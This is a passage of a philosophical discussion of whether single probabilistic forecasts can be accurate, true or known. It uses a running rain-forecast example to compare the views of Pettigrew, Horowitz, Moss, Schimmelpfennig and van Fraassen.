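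Pettigrew therefore separates accuracy from justification. For him, a personal probability is justified if no other number has a noticeably better expected accuracy, given the person's grounds for it. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, as the squared penalty is, this is equivalent to matching the objective probability of the event given those grounds. All four forecasters' probabilities are justified by this standard.

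Pettigrew also distinguishes the grounds a person uses from all the grounds the person has. Someone who has read the barometer but still says 30 percent bases the forecast on a real ground, the town's long-run frequency. Thirty percent is the right number given that frequency, but not given everything the person has seen.

However, we need a probability to calculate expected accuracy. Each forecaster in the table expects their own number to do best, so their expectations can't settle which forecast is right. Pettigrew uses objective probabilities, and admits that saying what these are is a substantial problem. Expected accuracy can explain why it is good for a forecast to match the chance, or the support given by the evidence, but it can't replace them.

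Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, argues that people ought to rate their own probabilities as the most accurate. She borrows an analogy from Lewis about consumer magazines that review one another. If a magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends a rival magazine that prefers a different toaster, its advice is inconsistent. For probabilities, this inconsistency arises only between forecasters with the same information, and only when the alternative is a specific number. The barometer forecaster expects "80 percent" to receive a penalty of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 he expects for his own 50 percent. But he expects "whatever the two-instrument forecaster says" to receive only 0.16, because she might say 20 percent. He can therefore trust her more than himself and still think that 80 percent would be a bad number for him to announce.

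Horowitz also looks for a notion of accuracy that depends less on numerical scores. Some critics object that adding up scores treats beliefs as gambles, in which a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Others say that the usual scores measure more than accuracy. Horowitz starts instead from guesses. Someone who must choose between two statements, and wants only to choose a true one, should pick the one they consider more probable. On her account, a personal probability is accurate to the extent that it leads to true guesses. She counts only choices between a true statement and a false one.

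If asked whether it will rain tomorrow, the two-instrument forecaster should guess yes, the barometer forecaster, at 50 percent, may guess either way, and the other two should guess no. If it rains, the two-instrument forecaster does best and the barometer forecaster comes second. The wind and climatological forecasters make the same wrong guess, even though 48 percent is closer to 100 than 30 percent is.

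Other questions can distinguish the two forecasters. Suppose a coin has a 40 percent chance of landing heads, and each forecaster must choose between "rain" and "heads". The wind forecaster picks rain, and the climatological forecaster picks heads. If it rains and the coin lands tails, only the wind forecaster is right. If it rains and the coin lands heads, both options are true and the question doesn't count. On wet days, then, such questions can only help the wind forecaster. Horowitz credits Gabrielle Kerbel with a precise version of this argument, which uses coins of every possible weighting.

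The argument assumes that people have opinions about coins that match the coins' chances. Horowitz imagines Tim and Jim, who have no opinions about anything except whether it is raining. Tim is 80 percent confident that it is, and Jim is 60 percent confident. They always make the same guess, so her account gives no grounds for calling Tim more accurate when it rains. She replies that we can compare the numbers apart from the people who hold them, by pairing each one with any possible probability for some false statement. An 80 percent probability for a truth never leads to fewer true guesses than a 60 percent one, and it leads to more if the false statement has a probability of, say, 70 percent. Two dollars are worth more than one, she adds, even if the vending machine has only one bottle of Coke left. The reply seems fair, but Horowitz acknowledges that it supports something weaker than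 Joyce's principle that getting closer to the truth always makes a person's own set of beliefs more accurate.

### Can a forecaster know that rain is 80 percent likely?

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a probabilistic belief can be true, and can even be knowledge. In her theory, as Schimmelpfennig describes it, a person who thinks it will probably rain fully believes something with a probabilistic content, rather than partly believing that it will rain. Moss represents that content as the set of all probability assignments that give rain more than 50 percent. The content of "rain is 80 percent likely" would be the set of assignments that give it exactly 80 percent.

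In Moss's brief account of truth for such beliefs, the belief that rain is 80 percent likely is true if and only if rain is 80 percent likely. On this account, 30 and 80 percent can't both be true, but that doesn't help anyone decide between them.

Schimmelpfennig argues that Moss needs to say more to answer a sceptic who rejects most claims to probabilistic knowledge. Suppose Thilo claims to know that his lottery ticket has probably lost. If he knows this, he should be able to rule out that it has certainly won. But he has only statistics, which aren't enough for him to know that he didn't win. The sceptic concludes that Thilo doesn't know that his ticket has probably lost. By the same argument, the two-instrument forecaster doesn't know that rain is likely.

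Moss answers that we can usually ignore the possibility of winning, much as we ignore the possibility that we are brains in vats. Schimmelpfennig finds this implausible, because people who buy lottery tickets think about winning all the time. She proposes that probabilistic beliefs are true relative to the perspective of the person judging them. From the perspective of someone who knows only how the lottery works, Thilo's chance of winning is 0.1 percent, so the statistics are enough to show that "Thilo has certainly won" is false.

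A perspective could supply a probability in two ways. Buchanan and Dogramaci propose using the probability that the judge's evidence supports. Schimmelpfennig prefers the physical chance at a particular time, and uses the judge's evidence only to choose that time. It should be the earliest time at which the evidence was admissible in Lewis's sense, meaning that it affected expectations only through the chance. For someone who hasn't heard the result of a lottery, that is just before the draw.

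She prefers chance because of cases like this one. Alice is told by letter that one ball in 1,000 is marked "winner" in a town lottery, and concludes that she has probably lost. The letter is false, because the officials have secretly arranged for 999 balls in 1,000 to win. But some secretaries have reversed the proportions for a few draws, including hers. Alice is right that she probably lost, but only by luck. If all that mattered was agreement with her evidence, her belief would have been just as good without the secretaries' change.

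The two versions give different results for the town's evening with a low barometer and a west wind. On the evidence version, each forecaster's number is true from his own perspective. On the chance version, the barometer, wind and two-instrument forecasters share a reference point because they all have evidence from this evening. If the table gives the physical chances, that reference point is 80 percent, and the forecasts of 50 and 48 are false even from their forecasters' own perspectives. The climatological forecaster has no evidence about this evening. His reference point seems to lie much earlier, when the chance of rain tomorrow may still have been 30 percent, which would make his forecast true from his perspective. It is odd that he could make his forecast worse by reading a barometer and correctly changing it to 50.

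Moss doesn't endorse relative truth, although she calls her theory "relativist-friendly". She discusses a case in which criminals in Paris, who have misleading evidence about where James Bond is, say he is unlikely to be in London. Spies in London, who have good reason to think he is there, overhear them. Moss says the criminals' belief isn't true in any sense, not even for them. Schimmelpfennig thinks her chance version can give the same result, because people with different evidence often share a reference point. But it can do so only if there are physical chances for them to share.

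### Calibration in place of truth

Van Fraassen accepts that a single forecast has no truth value, but he proposes calibration over many forecasts as a substitute for truth. When a meteorologist gives rain an 80 percent chance and the day stays dry, he writes, she "need not look ashamed", because one day's weather makes her forecast neither correct nor incorrect. After a year, we can check her calibration, which is how well her forecasts indicated the actual frequencies. He compares forecasters to scientists, who want their theories to be both true and informative, though bolder theories can more easily be false. Forecasters face a similar tension between being well calibrated and giving probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent.

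He uses this to explain why probabilities should be coherent, without mentioning bets. A set of forecasts is unreasonable from the start if no possible events could vindicate it. He imagines being asked about a cold, overcast December day in Toronto. He consults an almanac and gives precipitation of any kind a probability of 1/5, and he looks out of the window and gives snow 1/3. Each figure might be the correct frequency for some set of days. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so over any set of days given both forecasts, precipitation would be at least as frequent as snow. His forecast for snow is 13 points higher than his forecast for precipitation, so at least one of them would always be off by more than 6 points.

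If a person's probabilities are coherent, we can always imagine a set of cases whose frequencies match them as closely as we like. Suppose someone gives rain 20 percent, snow 10 percent and dry weather 70 percent. We can imagine ten days with that forecast, with rain on two, snow on one and dry weather on seven. Less round probabilities need more imaginary days. Van Fraassen proved that a person's probabilities can be vindicated in this way if and only if they obey the rules of probability. Frequencies therefore lead to the same rules that de Finetti derived from betting prices.

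Pettigrew objects that calibration is too easy to achieve to be what forecasters should aim for. Suppose someone in the town gives rain and dry weather a 50 percent chance each, every day. Over 1,000 days, this person gives 50 percent to 2,000 statements, and exactly 1,000 of them come true, whatever the weather. Van Fraassen's definition avoids this by checking the forecasts for each kind of event separately. It rains on only 300 of the 1,000 days, so the forecasts of rain are 20 points too high. But a forecaster who gives rain a 30 percent chance every day still passes.

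A more serious objection is that calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Van Fraassen's test of reasonableness doesn't distinguish among the town's four forecasts, because we can imagine a long run of days with rain on 30, 48, 50 or 80 percent of them. His measure of actual calibration doesn't help either if we apply it to tomorrow alone. The frequency of rain on a single day is either 0 or 100 percent, so only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent can be perfectly calibrated. The 80 percent forecast misses by 20 points if it rains and by 80 if it doesn't, so the measure gives only the forecast's distance from the outcome.

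Van Fraassen can reply that he meant his standard to apply to a forecaster's whole activity and not to the forecast for one day, since he thinks no forecast for one day is correct. All four of the town's forecasters meet that standard.
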